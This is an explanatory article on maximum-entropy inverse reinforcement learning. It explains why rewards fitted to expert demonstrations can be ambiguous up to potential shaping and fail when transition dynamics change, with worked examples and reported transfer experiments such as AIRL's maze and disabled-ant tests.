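# Using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning rewards in new environments: how they fail and which assumptions make them transfer

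## Background: what maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning recovers

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations by a competent agent, called the expert. A reward function assigns a number to each action an agent might take in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. But many reward functions are hard to write. For example, people can show how to drive but would struggle to score every moment of a drive. Rudolf Kalman studied a version of the inverse problem in control theory in 1964, economists took it up in the 1970s, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed it for machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

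Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness in its choices. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). Gleave and Toyer, in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describe its later, causal form as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

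The case for learning a reward instead of copying the expert's behaviour is that copied behaviour suits only the setting in which the expert showed it, whereas a reward might let a learner work out new behaviour when the setting changes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, compare this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a model of people's decision rules alone predicts badly after their circumstances change, because the rules change too. The comparison holds only if the method recovers the expert's actual reward.

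### Environments, policies and rewards

The standard description of a setting is a Markov decision process. In the Pittsburgh taxi-driving problem for which Ziebart and colleagues built their method, the *states* are more than 300,000 road segments, and the *actions* are the moves a driver can make from one segment to the next, about 900,000 in all. The *transition law*, P(s'|s,a), is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. On a road map, a left turn always leads to the road on the left, but on ice the same turn of the wheel can have several outcomes. The *reward* f(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s. For a driver it is mostly negative, reflecting time, fuel and stress. The *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

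A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "at this junction, take the bridge four times out of five". The *value function* V(s) of a policy is the expected total discounted reward for starting in s and following the policy. A segment next to the destination has a high value even if it is slow and potholed. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding f given the policy and the transition law.

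Suppose first that the expert is optimal, so in every state it takes an action with the highest expected total reward. Its behaviour then shows which action it ranks first but not by how much, so we learn almost nothing about f. Ziebart and colleagues point out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. So does any other constant, because every policy then earns the same total. A less trivial reward gives 1 for the expert's action in each state and 0 for all others, which also makes the expert optimal. Cao and colleagues let the reward for the expert's action vary freely from state to state, which is too general, because a large reward in one state can draw the agent away from the expert's action in another. Even if the reward can't vary that freely, a very wide range of rewards fits the same behaviour.

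### The entropy-regularised expert

The entropy assumption supplies the missing "by how much". An entropy-regularised expert chooses its policy to maximise the expected discounted sum of

f(s,a) + λ H(π(·|s)),

where H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of the action choice in state s. Entropy is zero when the expert always does the same thing and largest when it picks evenly among all actions. The weight λ is the temperature. People do not literally collect a bonus for being unpredictable; the term is a way to model an expert who mostly takes good actions and sometimes takes worse ones, and real demonstrators may not fit it.

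Two equations describe this expert's optimal behaviour. Write Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards:

Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s').

The value of a state is then a softened maximum over its actions, and this is the soft Bellman equation:

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), with the sum over all actions a.

The policy that attains this value is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

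Suppose a state has two actions with Q-values of 2 and 1. At λ = 1 the expert takes the better one 73% of the time. At λ = 0.1 it almost never takes the worse one, and at λ = 10 it takes the better one only 52.5% of the time. As λ falls to zero, the softened maximum becomes an ordinary maximum and the expert becomes optimal.

Unlike an ordinary value, the soft value also includes a bonus for having more options. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. A driver who picks evenly between the two first turns uses the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. For the entropy-regularised expert without discounting, the fork after the shared stretch adds λ log 2 to the value of turning onto it, so the expert uses each route a third of the time.

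What an observer gains is visible in the policy equation. For two actions a and b in the same state, V(s) cancels and

λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

A driver who takes the bridge three times as often as the tunnel values the bridge more by λ log 3, or about 1.1λ. This preference rules out a constant reward, which would give all actions equal Q-values and lead the expert to choose evenly among them. Doubling the reward also changes the policy, so the scale of f is no longer arbitrary if λ is known. If λ is unknown, the data determine only the ratio f/λ.

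### Entropy over paths and entropy over choices

The 2008 method of Ziebart and colleagues starts from a probability distribution over whole paths rather than from policies. Among the distributions that match the demonstrations on average, it chooses the one with the highest entropy, which makes the fewest additional commitments. When every action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so paths with equal total reward are equally likely.

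This no longer holds when outcomes are random. To keep the calculation tractable, the 2008 paper multiplies each path's weight by the probabilities of the transitions along it, assuming that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer simplify an example from Ziebart's thesis to show where that assumption fails. An agent can take a slow, safe route to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The shortcut has an expected reward of −49.5. In the path distribution, however, the successful path's weight is based on its full reward and then only halved, while the unsuccessful path has a weight near zero. Without discounting, the shortcut's value is therefore about 1 − log 2, or 0.31. If the slower route is discounted enough, the path model predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, as though it could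 choose the successful outcome for a penalty of log 2.

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, fixes this problem by replacing path entropy with causal entropy. The entropy of a path is the entropy of the agent's choices plus the entropy of the environment's responses. The agent directly controls only its choices, and a model that maximises the sum favours actions with uncertain results. Causal entropy counts only the entropy of the agent's choice at each step, given what the agent knows by then. Maximising it leads to the soft Bellman equation above, in which Q averages V over the possible next states. When transitions are deterministic, the environment's part is zero and the two versions coincide, so the path version worked well enough for road maps. The causal version is the appropriate one for environments with random transitions,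 and "maximum-entropy" refers to it from here on.

### Fitting a reward to demonstrations

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning usually starts with a reward that is a weighted sum of features, f(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), where φ lists measurable properties of a state and action and θ holds the weights. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features for the taxis, such as miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns. Gleave and Toyer describe the following procedure, with λ set to 1.

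1. From the demonstrations, compute the average discounted total of each feature: so many miles of interstate, so many hard lefts.
2. Pick initial weights θ.
3. Find the policy that is optimal for θ by soft value iteration, which means applying the equations for Q and V over and over until V settles. (With a fixed final step, one pass backwards from the end suffices.) For γ below 1 the iteration always converges, and to a single answer.
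4. Run this policy forward through the transition law and compute the feature totals that it would produce.
5. Raise the weight of every feature that the expert accumulates more of than the policy does, and lower the weight of every feature it accumulates less of, in proportion to the gap.
6. Return to step 3 until the gaps are negligible.

Two derivations lead to the same update for the reward weights θ. The first finds the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the expert's feature totals, with θ as the multipliers that enforce the match. The second maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations under the entropy-regularised model. It also covers nonlinear rewards, such as neural networks, by replacing the features in the update with the gradient of the reward. The feature-matching justification no longer applies in that case, but Gleave and Toyer report that the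 method still appears to work well in practice.

If the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, a policy that matches the expert's feature totals earns the same true reward as the expert, whatever the true weights are. This guarantee covers only behaviour in the environment of the demonstrations. It does not ensure that the learned weights θ match the true weights.

### All the rewards that fit

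How far the reward remains open has an exact answer. Set aside the shortage of data and suppose that the observer knows the policy, the transition law, γ and λ perfectly. (An observer who watched for long enough could get the first two by counting, as Cao and colleagues note, if every state is reachable from every other.) Take logarithms in the policy equation to get λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), insert the definition of Q, and rearrange:

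f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')],

where the expectation runs over the next state s' given s and a. The first term is known. So anyone who also knew the expert's value function could read off the reward.

Nobody observes the value function, and the policy turns out to hold no information about it. This is Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues: for any function v that assigns a number to each state, there is exactly one reward,

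f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')],

for which π is the optimal policy and v the value function. The rearrangement above already proves that there can be at most one. To see that this f does the job, put it into the soft Bellman equation and try v as the solution. The terms in E[v(s')] cancel, which leaves λ log Σ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ) on the right-hand side, and since the probabilities sum to 1 this is just v(s). So v solves the equation. For γ below 1 the equation has only one solution, hence v is the value function, and the policy equation then returns π. Cao and colleagues prove the uniqueness step directly: they take the gap between the true value function and v, and show by Jensen's inequality that its smallest entry cannot be below zero nor its largest above.

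A two-room example shows how different the fitting rewards can look. An agent can stay or move to the other room, and moves always succeed. The observed agent chooses the right-hand room 80% of the time, whichever room it is in. We set γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and v = 0 for the left room, then try three values of v for the right room.

| State and action | Observed probability | Reward if v(right) = 0 | Reward if v(right) = 1.54 | Reward if v(right) = −2 |
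|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left room, stay | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Left room, move | 0.8 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 1.58 |
| Right room, stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.07 | −0.42 |
| Right room, move | 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.07 | −3.61 |

All three columns produce the observed behaviour exactly. The middle one (v = 1.54) is the natural reading, in which the reward depends only on the room and the right-hand room is better by 1.54. In the last column, being in the right-hand room is not rewarding in itself; the agent gets a reward for crossing into it and a large penalty for crossing back. The column with v = 0 contains only the logarithms of the observed probabilities.

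That column is an example of the log-policy reward, λ log π(a|s), which fits every entropy-regularised expert in every environment. It rewards the agent for doing in each state what the expert tended to do there. Some fitting methods also recover this reward. Cao and colleagues examine a version of the path model with a separate free reward for each time step, state and action, and find that the best fit is the log-policy reward, up to a constant for each time step.

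A reward has |S| × |A| entries, one for each state and action. The policy has as many probabilities, but they must sum to 1 in each state, so it supplies only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent facts. This leaves |S| numbers undetermined, the values v(s). In the two-room example, there are two free numbers for four reward entries. Cao and colleagues ran a numerical test with 10 states and 5 actions, which gives 10 free numbers for 50 reward entries. They searched for a reward that fit the expert's policy, starting from six random points. The fitted reward reproduced the policy with errors on the order of one in ten thousand, but it did not match the true reward. More data would not have helped, because they had supplied the exact policy and transition law.

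One of the |S| free numbers does not affect behaviour. Raising v by c in every state adds (1 − γ)c to every reward, which does not change what the agent does under any transition law. Behaviour alone can therefore, at best, identify the reward up to a constant. The other |S| − 1 numbers can change what the agent does when the transition law changes.

### Potential shaping, the feasible reward set and transfer loss

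The free part of the formula was known before anyone applied it to entropy-regularised experts. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell studied how a designer might add hints to a reward to speed up learning without changing what the agent finally learns. In their method, potential shaping, the designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s'. Along a path these additions cancel, apart from a term fixed by the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to the full set of transformations that preserve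 optimal policies.

Gleave and Toyer extend the invariance to entropy-regularised agents. Shaping lowers V(s), and Q(s,a) for every action in s, by Φ(s), so the difference Q − V and the policy do not change. The free part of Theorem 1, v(s) − γE[v(s')], is the expected value of such a shaping term with Φ = −v. Any two rewards that fit the same entropy-regularised expert therefore differ only by potential shaping. This does not hold for an expert that is optimal without entropy regularisation, since many rewards unrelated by shaping share an optimal policy.

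A shaping term defined on the move from s to s' leaves the optimal policy unchanged under every transition law. A reward f(s,a) contains only the term's expected value under the transition law of the demonstrations. That value stays fixed when the law changes, so it can change which policy is optimal in the new environment.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) defines the *feasible reward set* as all rewards in the learner's allowed class for which the expert's behaviour is optimal. If the class is unrestricted, the set contains every reward that equals the true reward plus a shaping term of the form v(s) − γE[v(s')], where v is any function of the state. These rewards form an |S|-dimensional affine subspace that passes through the true reward. The expectation depends on the transition law,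 so the directions of the subspace depend on the environment.

The same geometry explains which feasible reward the fitting procedure returns. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour observe that the shaping directions are perpendicular to the difference between any two policies' visit frequencies, meaning the discounted share of time each policy spends on each state and action. With one weight per state and action, step 5 of the procedure moves the weights along such a difference, so with exact data the updates never change the shaping part of the reward. The returned reward therefore keeps whatever shaping the initial guess contained, and starting from zero is also a guess.

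To judge the result in a new environment one needs a measure of harm, and the distance between two rewards will not do, since a large difference may leave behaviour untouched. *Transfer loss* measures the consequences instead. Take the learned reward into the new environment and compute the policy that is optimal for it there. Score that policy by the true reward, then subtract the score from the best that any policy could achieve:

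transfer loss = (best achievable value under the true reward) − (value, under the true reward, of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward).

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour include the entropy bonus in both values, so a policy that collects the same true reward with less varied choices also incurs some loss. They call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of transition laws if its loss is at most ε under every law in the set. A reward identified up to a constant has zero loss under all of them. An experimenter can compute the loss only where the true reward is known, as in a simulation, and otherwise has to rely on a theorem that bounds it.

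## Why a reward that fits the demonstrations can fail elsewhere

A learner that fits the expert's policy perfectly still ends up with the true reward f plus some shaping term:

f̂(s,a) = f(s,a) + γ E_old[Φ(s')] − Φ(s).

E_old averages over next states under the transition law of the demonstrations. The potential Φ is V − v, the expert's real value function minus the free function v of Theorem 1. This term is harmless in the old environment.

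Under a new transition law, whose averages are written E_new, part of it can. Adding and subtracting γE_new[Φ(s')] separates the harmless part from the rest:

f̂(s,a) = f(s,a) + (γ E_new[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)) + γ (E_old[Φ(s')] − E_new[Φ(s')]).

The first bracket is a proper shaping term for the new environment, so it cancels there. The last term does not cancel, and acts as a real reward for taking action a in state s, based on where that action used to lead. It is zero if the action's outcomes have not changed, and otherwise grows with how much probability has moved and with the spread of Φ. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point for deterministic environments and call a reward "disentangled" if it avoids this problem.

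### Two states with the actions swapped

The smallest example has two states and two actions. From either state, action 0 leads to state 0 and action 1 leads to state 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, whatever the action. Here γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

The soft Bellman equation is then V(s) = f(s) + log(exp(0.9 V(0)) + exp(0.9 V(1))). The logarithm is the same in both states, so V(1) − V(0) = 1. Action 1 is therefore better than action 0 by 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the expert picks it with probability e^0.9/(1 + e^0.9) = 0.711. Solving the equation gives V(0) = 12.41 and V(1) = 13.41, which include the entropy bonus.

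In both states, the log-policy reward is log 0.711 = −0.34 for action 1 and log 0.289 = −1.24 for action 0. By Theorem 1 with v = 0, an agent with this reward picks action 1 with probability 0.711, as the expert does, and both states have a value of 0.

Every state is also worth 0 under any other transition law, so where an action leads doesn't affect the agent's choice. The agent therefore repeats the expert's action probabilities in any environment with the same states and actions.

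If the effects of the actions are swapped, so that action 1 leads to state 0 and action 0 to state 1, the agent still picks action 1 with probability 0.711, which now takes it to the worthless state. Starting in state 0, it is in state 1 with probability 0.289 at every later step. The discount weights of the later steps add up to 9, so it collects 9 × 0.289 = 2.60 in discounted true reward. An agent with the true reward would pick action 0 with probability 0.711 and collect 9 × 0.711 = 6.40. Choosing actions uniformly at random would yield 4.50, so using the learned reward is worse than having no information. The two policies are equally random, so their entropy bonuses cancel and the transfer loss is 6.40 − 2.60 = 3.80. If the agent drops the entropy bonus in the new environment and simply maximises the learned reward, it takes action 1 every time, never leaves state 0 and earns nothing,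 while the best policy would earn 9.

The leftover term accounts for all of this. For the log-policy reward, Φ is the expert's value function V. The swap adds 0.9 × (13.41 − 12.41) = 0.9 to action 1 and subtracts the same amount from action 0, a distortion of 1.8 in favour of action 1. The true reward now favours action 0 by 0.9, so the net preference is 0.9 in favour of action 1, the same as before the swap.

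Other rewards in the feasible set fail to different degrees. In this example, the degree depends only on the difference d = v(1) − v(0), and after the swap the agent prefers action 1 by 0.9 − 1.8d. The true reward has d = 1 and the log-policy reward has d = 0. With one weight per state and action and all weights starting at zero, the standard fitting procedure's updates don't change the shaping part of the reward. It therefore returns the feasible reward with the smallest sum of squares, which has d = 0.45.

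| | True reward | Log-policy reward | Reward fitted from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0, action 0 | 0 | −1.24 | −0.47 |
| State 0, action 1 | 0 | −0.34 | 0.02 |
| State 1, action 0 | 1 | −1.24 | −0.02 |
| State 1, action 1 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.47 |
| Chance of action 1 before the swap | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| Chance of action 1 after the swap | 0.289 | 0.711 | 0.524 |
| Discounted true reward from state 0 after the swap | 6.40 | 2.60 | 4.29 |
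| Transfer loss | 0 | 3.80 | 1.20 |

The reward fitted from zero gives part of the credit to being in state 1 and part to taking the action that used to lead there. After the swap, these two parts favor opposite actions and nearly cancel, so the agent does slightly worse than if it chose at random. Someone who knew that the true reward depends only on the state could have ruled out both learned columns.

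A change much smaller than a complete swap can still do a lot of damage, depending on which feasible reward the learner holds. Suppose that each action has its old effect with probability 1 − q and the opposite effect with probability q. The agent's preference for action 1 is then 0.9 − 1.8qd. At q = 0.01, the true reward gives 0.882 and the log-policy reward gives 0.9, so the two agents behave almost identically. But a feasible reward with d = 100 gives −0.9, so its agent heads for state 0 instead, even though all three rewards fit the demonstrations exactly. A small change in the dynamics is therefore safe only if the leftover potential is also small. For the log-policy reward, that potential is the expert's value function, so the reward's error is limited by how much better some states are than others.

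### Is the expert myopic?

Fu and colleagues analyse an adversarial method that returns the log-policy reward. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's actions from the learner's, and trains the learner to produce actions that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. The classifier estimates the probability that an action came from the expert as exp(f̂(s,a)) / (exp(f̂(s,a)) + π(a|s)), where π is the learner's current policy and f̂ is also the learned reward. When the learner's policy matches the expert's, the best classifier assigns every action a probability of one half. Then exp(f̂) must equal π, so f̂ is the log-policy reward for λ = 1. Fu and colleagues consider this reward good enough for imitation but unsuitable for transfer, and in several of their experiments it did little more than make agents mimic the expert.

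Cao and colleagues give a more general explanation, claiming that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume a myopic expert, one who considers only the immediate reward. They criticise the path model, which multiplies a path's transition probabilities by the exponential of its total reward. For an entropy-regularised expert, the transition probabilities are instead multiplied by the expert's action probabilities. Matching the two expressions factor by factor requires π(a|s) to be proportional to exp(f(s,a)). The policy equation gives that result only when λ = 1 and the value function is constant.

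This is wrong as a description of what the maximum-entropy model predicts for a given reward. The causal-entropy policy depends on Q, which includes the discounted value of everything that follows. The path model also accounts for the future. It has one normalising constant for whole paths, so the probability of an action depends on the combined weight of all the paths that continue from it, and the factors need not match one by one. In the two-state example, the true reward does not depend on the action, so a myopic expert would choose each action half the time. The causal-entropy expert chooses action 1 with probability 0.711, entirely because of future value. The path model without discounting gives 0.731 at every step except the last, since each visit to state 1 multiplies the weight of a path by e.

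The claim is more accurate as a description of what a fit can return. For example, Cao and colleagues derive the log-policy reward for a version of the path model that is a variant of guided cost learning. An agent with that reward behaves the same whether or not it looks ahead, because no state is better than any other. In that sense the fitted expert is myopic, even though the real one was not. This algebraic argument applies fully only when outcomes are random. If every action has a single certain outcome, all paths start in the same state, and there is no final bonus, then shaping cancels along each path and the true reward fits just as well. The problem is then the choice among equally good fits, not the assumed expert. In either case, as Cao and colleagues warn, the output of such a method may not predict the behavior of agents who face different transition probabilities.

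### A failure without any entropy

The failure can also occur without noisy experts or logarithms of probabilities. Fu and colleagues give a counterexample with three states, S, A and B, an ordinary optimal expert and no discounting. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, both with a reward of 0. The only move from A or B is back to S, with a reward of +1 from A and −1 from B. The expert takes a, returns to S for a reward of 1, and repeats this forever.

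Now shift each reward one step earlier, so that the agent gets +1 for taking a in S, −1 for taking b, and nothing on the way back. This is potential shaping with Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −1, and the optimal policy is unchanged. A person reading the learned reward would see nothing odd in it, since a is the good action and b the bad one. But if the environment changes so that a leads to B and b leads to A, an agent with this reward keeps taking a and loses 1 on every return trip, without end. (The infinite loss comes from leaving out the discount. With γ = 0.9 and the shaped rewards adjusted to ±0.9, the agent loses 4.74 in total where it could have gained 4.74.)

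The learned reward would still have worked after the change if it had given +1 for moving from S to A, whichever action caused the move. This suggests letting the learned reward depend on the next state as well.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

The remedy introduces a second, worse ambiguity. An agent choosing an action cares only about the expected reward over the possible next states, so how the reward is divided among those states can't be inferred from the demonstrations. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the term S'-redistribution for any change to the reward that preserves those expectations. They prove that the policy of an entropy-regularised expert determines a reward R(s,a,s') only up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution.

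Their Lemma 114 applies to any true reward, any old and new transition laws, and any target value for each state and action. It shows that there is a second reward that has the same expected value as the true one for every state and action under the old law, and has the target values under the new law wherever the two laws differ. To prove this for one state and action, let the vectors p and q hold the old and new probabilities of the next states, and let x hold the unknown rewards for those next states. The second reward must satisfy two linear equations: p·x equals the old expected reward, and q·x equals the target. If p and q differ, they are linearly independent because both sum to 1, so the equations have a solution.

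Suppose, for example, that an action used to lead to A or B with equal probability, and now leads to A 60% of the time. The true reward is 0 for both outcomes. A learner that assigned 50 to A and −50 to B would still predict the correct average of 0 in the old environment, but would predict 10 in the new one. If the probability of A had risen only to 51%, rewards of 500 and −500 would produce the same error. The lemma puts no limit on the size of the rewards. If the learner does, the error from a change in the probabilities is at most that limit times the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities, so a small change can cause only a limited error.

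Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a grid that wraps around at its edges. In training, the floor is slippery: an agent that moves right lands one cell to the right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work likewise. In deployment, every move goes straight. One reward gives 1 for landing anywhere to the right, including diagonally, and −1 for landing anywhere to the left. Another gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal on that side, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, both rewards average 1 for moving right, −1 for moving left and 0 for moving up or down, so demonstrations there cannot distinguish them. In deployment, an agent maximizing the first reward moves right, while one maximizing the second moves left.

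The lemma implies that no method with this ambiguity can guarantee even the correct optimal policies once the transition law has changed, even if it changes for only one state and action. A stronger version uses a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and tracks the worst-case loss from optimising one reward in place of the other. For any observed policy, the rewards that fit it include pairs whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1. Such a pair can be built from a reward that averages to zero under the old transition law but not under the new one. Adding a very large multiple of this reward to the true reward gives one member, and subtracting the same multiple gives the other. Both results also hold for experts who are optimal without entropy regularisation. They concern the worst reward in the feasible set and do not predict which reward a particular algorithm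 will return.

Restricting the learner to rewards of the form f(s,a) removes this second ambiguity only by assumption. Cao and colleagues note that in a fixed environment nothing is lost by replacing a next-state reward with its expected value. The replacement does lose information when the transition law changes. If the expert in the two-state example earned its 1 for arriving in state 1, then f(s,a) would be 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. A learner could recover these numbers perfectly and still go to the wrong state after the swap. The transfer results for f(s,a) therefore presuppose that the true reward is given for the state and action themselves and does not contain the old transition law.

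Changing the discount factor can cause a similar failure, even when the shaping depends on the transition itself. Skalse and Abate consider an agent that can go from s0 to s2 directly or through s1. With γ = 0.9, adding 90 to the reward for the first step of the detour and subtracting 100 from the second leaves the detour's discounted return unchanged, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. With γ = 0.95, the same changes lower the return by 5. Scaling up both numbers can make this loss arbitrarily large, so a learner that knows the new environment's transition probabilities can still fail there if it plans with a higher discount factor than the expert used.

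### What exact transfer requires

In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove that a learned reward can generalise to new transition laws only if the learner has identified the expert's reward up to a constant. The theorem concerns exact transfer to a full-dimensional set of laws, one that contains some law and every sufficiently small adjustment of its probabilities.

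For an entropy-regularised expert and rewards of the form f(s,a), the reason fits in a few steps.

1. Suppose that the learned reward and the true reward lead to the same policy under some law in the interior of the set and under all small adjustments of it. By Theorem 1, the difference between the two rewards is a shaping term under that law, with some potential Φ.
2. Adjust the outcome probabilities of a single action in a single state. The two policies must still agree, so the same difference must also be a shaping term under the adjusted law, with some potential Φ'.
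3. Every state still has at least one action whose outcomes have not changed. For those actions the two shaping terms are equal, so the gap u = Φ' − Φ satisfies u(s) = γE[u(s')] in every state. The largest absolute value of u is then at most γ times itself, which is possible only if u is zero. The potential has not changed.
4. For the adjusted action, the shaping terms can now be equal only if E[Φ(s')] is the same before and after the adjustment.
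5. If Φ had different values in two states, moving a little probability from one to the other would change E[Φ(s')]. So Φ is constant, and the learned reward differs from the true one by a constant.

The theorem also covers experts who must respect safety limits, such as a cap on the expected discounted total of some cost, and these limits add another source of error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, with a strictly convex regulariser such as negative entropy, an expert under such a cap behaves like an unconstrained agent whose reward includes a fixed penalty per unit of cost, just large enough to keep the agent within the cap. A learner that ignores the cap can recover this combined reward and reproduce the behaviour. But the right penalty depends on the environment, and the learned reward still includes the old penalty in environments where the cap is easier to meet and the penalty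 should be smaller. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that identifying the reward up to potential shaping depends on the entropy assumption, and in general fails under other regularisers or under safety constraints.

The requirement is severe because one reward must work after any small change to any action in any state. Fu and colleagues define a disentangled reward relative to a chosen set of transition laws, so the requirement can be weaker if the set is smaller. By step 4, a leftover potential does no harm as long as no change in the set alters the potential's expected value at the next state. Suppose a delivery robot will work in the same building where the expert demonstrated, and the only difference is a wet stretch of floor where a certain move ends in cell x more often and in cell y less often. The learner then needs a reward whose leftover potential is equal at x and y. This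 is one condition, whereas identification up to a constant would impose |S| − 1, and the learner can be wrong about the rest of the building without any transfer loss.

The requirement is weaker still if the policy doesn't have to match the true reward's policy exactly. In the swapped two-state environment, only d = 1 gives an exact match, but any d above 0.5 makes action 0 the preferred action. With any such d, an agent that drops the entropy bonus and always takes its preferred action would collect the full 9.

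## Transfer failures measured in experiments

The two-state example proves that a reward can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still fail in a new environment, but it doesn't prove that real algorithms return such rewards. The tests below all use simulations, where the experimenters know the true reward and hide it from the learner. Shaping causes some of the failures, but others have different causes and need different remedies.

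### A moved wall and a disabled ant

The early transfer tests come from Fu and colleagues, who tested their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). It extends the classifier method that returns the log-policy reward. AIRL learns the sum of a reward g and a shaping term γh(s') − h(s), where h is a potential. After training, the user discards h and uses only g in the new environment. The h term can absorb the shaping, but some may remain in g if g can depend on the action. If g and the true reward both depend only on the state, they are equal up to a constant under conditions that Fu and colleagues specify.

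Fu and colleagues began with randomly generated environments of 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for any action in state 0 and 0 elsewhere. They fitted a state-action reward, which has 64 entries, and a state-only reward, which has 16. The policy supplies only 48 independent probabilities, too few to determine the state-action reward. They subtracted the mean from each fitted reward, since a constant doesn't affect behaviour. The state-only reward then matched the true reward, while the state-action reward contained shaping. The environments were small enough for soft value iteration, so approximate planning can't explain the shaping. But the test favoured the state-only reward, because the true reward depended only on the state.

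Two larger tasks change between training and testing. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. During training it has to go around a wall on the left, but at test time the wall has moved and it has to go around on the right. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learns to run forwards, and then the experimenters shrink and disable its two front legs.

Fu and colleagues trained the expert policy on the true reward with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the changed environment, they trained a new policy on each learned reward. Besides AIRL, they tested GAN-GCL, an adversarial form of guided cost learning that classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps. They also tested generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which learns a policy but no reusable reward, so they transferred the policy itself.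 The scores are true rewards averaged over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, old policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| TRPO on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

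The two AIRL rows are the most informative, because they differ only in whether g can depend on the action. In the maze, the agent trained on the state-only reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The agent trained on the state-action reward did slightly worse than GAIL's copied policy, because the reward led it along the expert's old route, which the wall now blocked. An agent trained on the log-policy reward would behave the same way.

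GAN-GCL failed even with a state-only reward, but it also did badly on three of four standard tasks that involved no transfer. On one of them, a simulated swimmer, it scored −10.6, compared with −11.5 for random actions and 141.1 for the expert. Because it had trouble learning tasks in the first place, its failures in new environments aren't evidence about transfer.

The ant result is harder to interpret. With the state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, while ants trained by the other learning methods didn't move forwards at all. But it earned only 41% of what TRPO earned with the true reward. TRPO's score shows that the damaged body could do better and that the optimiser could find a better policy, so the shortfall comes from the learned reward, which may be wrong or just hard to optimise. The crawling ant also got into postures that the healthy ant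 never demonstrated, so the reward may have been learned without data on them.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On the simulated half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only reward, while the expert scored 1811.2.

### Rewards that are flat away from the demonstrations

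Rewards can also fail when the transition law stays the same. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) changed only the agent's starting position or goal. They attribute the resulting failures to the maximum-entropy objective, which raises the reward where the expert goes and lowers it where the current policy goes instead. A flexible reward, such as a neural network, can satisfy this objective by being high along the demonstrated paths and equally low everywhere else. An agent that starts away from those paths then gets no information about which way to move.

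Their own method, behavioural cloning inverse reinforcement learning (BC-IRL), judges a reward by the policy that it produces. It alternates between two steps.

1. Update the policy with a reinforcement learning algorithm, using the current reward.
2. Measure the squared difference between the policy's actions and the expert's on the demonstrations, work out how a change in the reward would have changed the policy update, and adjust the reward to shrink the difference.

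The policy explores during the first step, so the reward also has to give useful guidance in states that the expert never visited.

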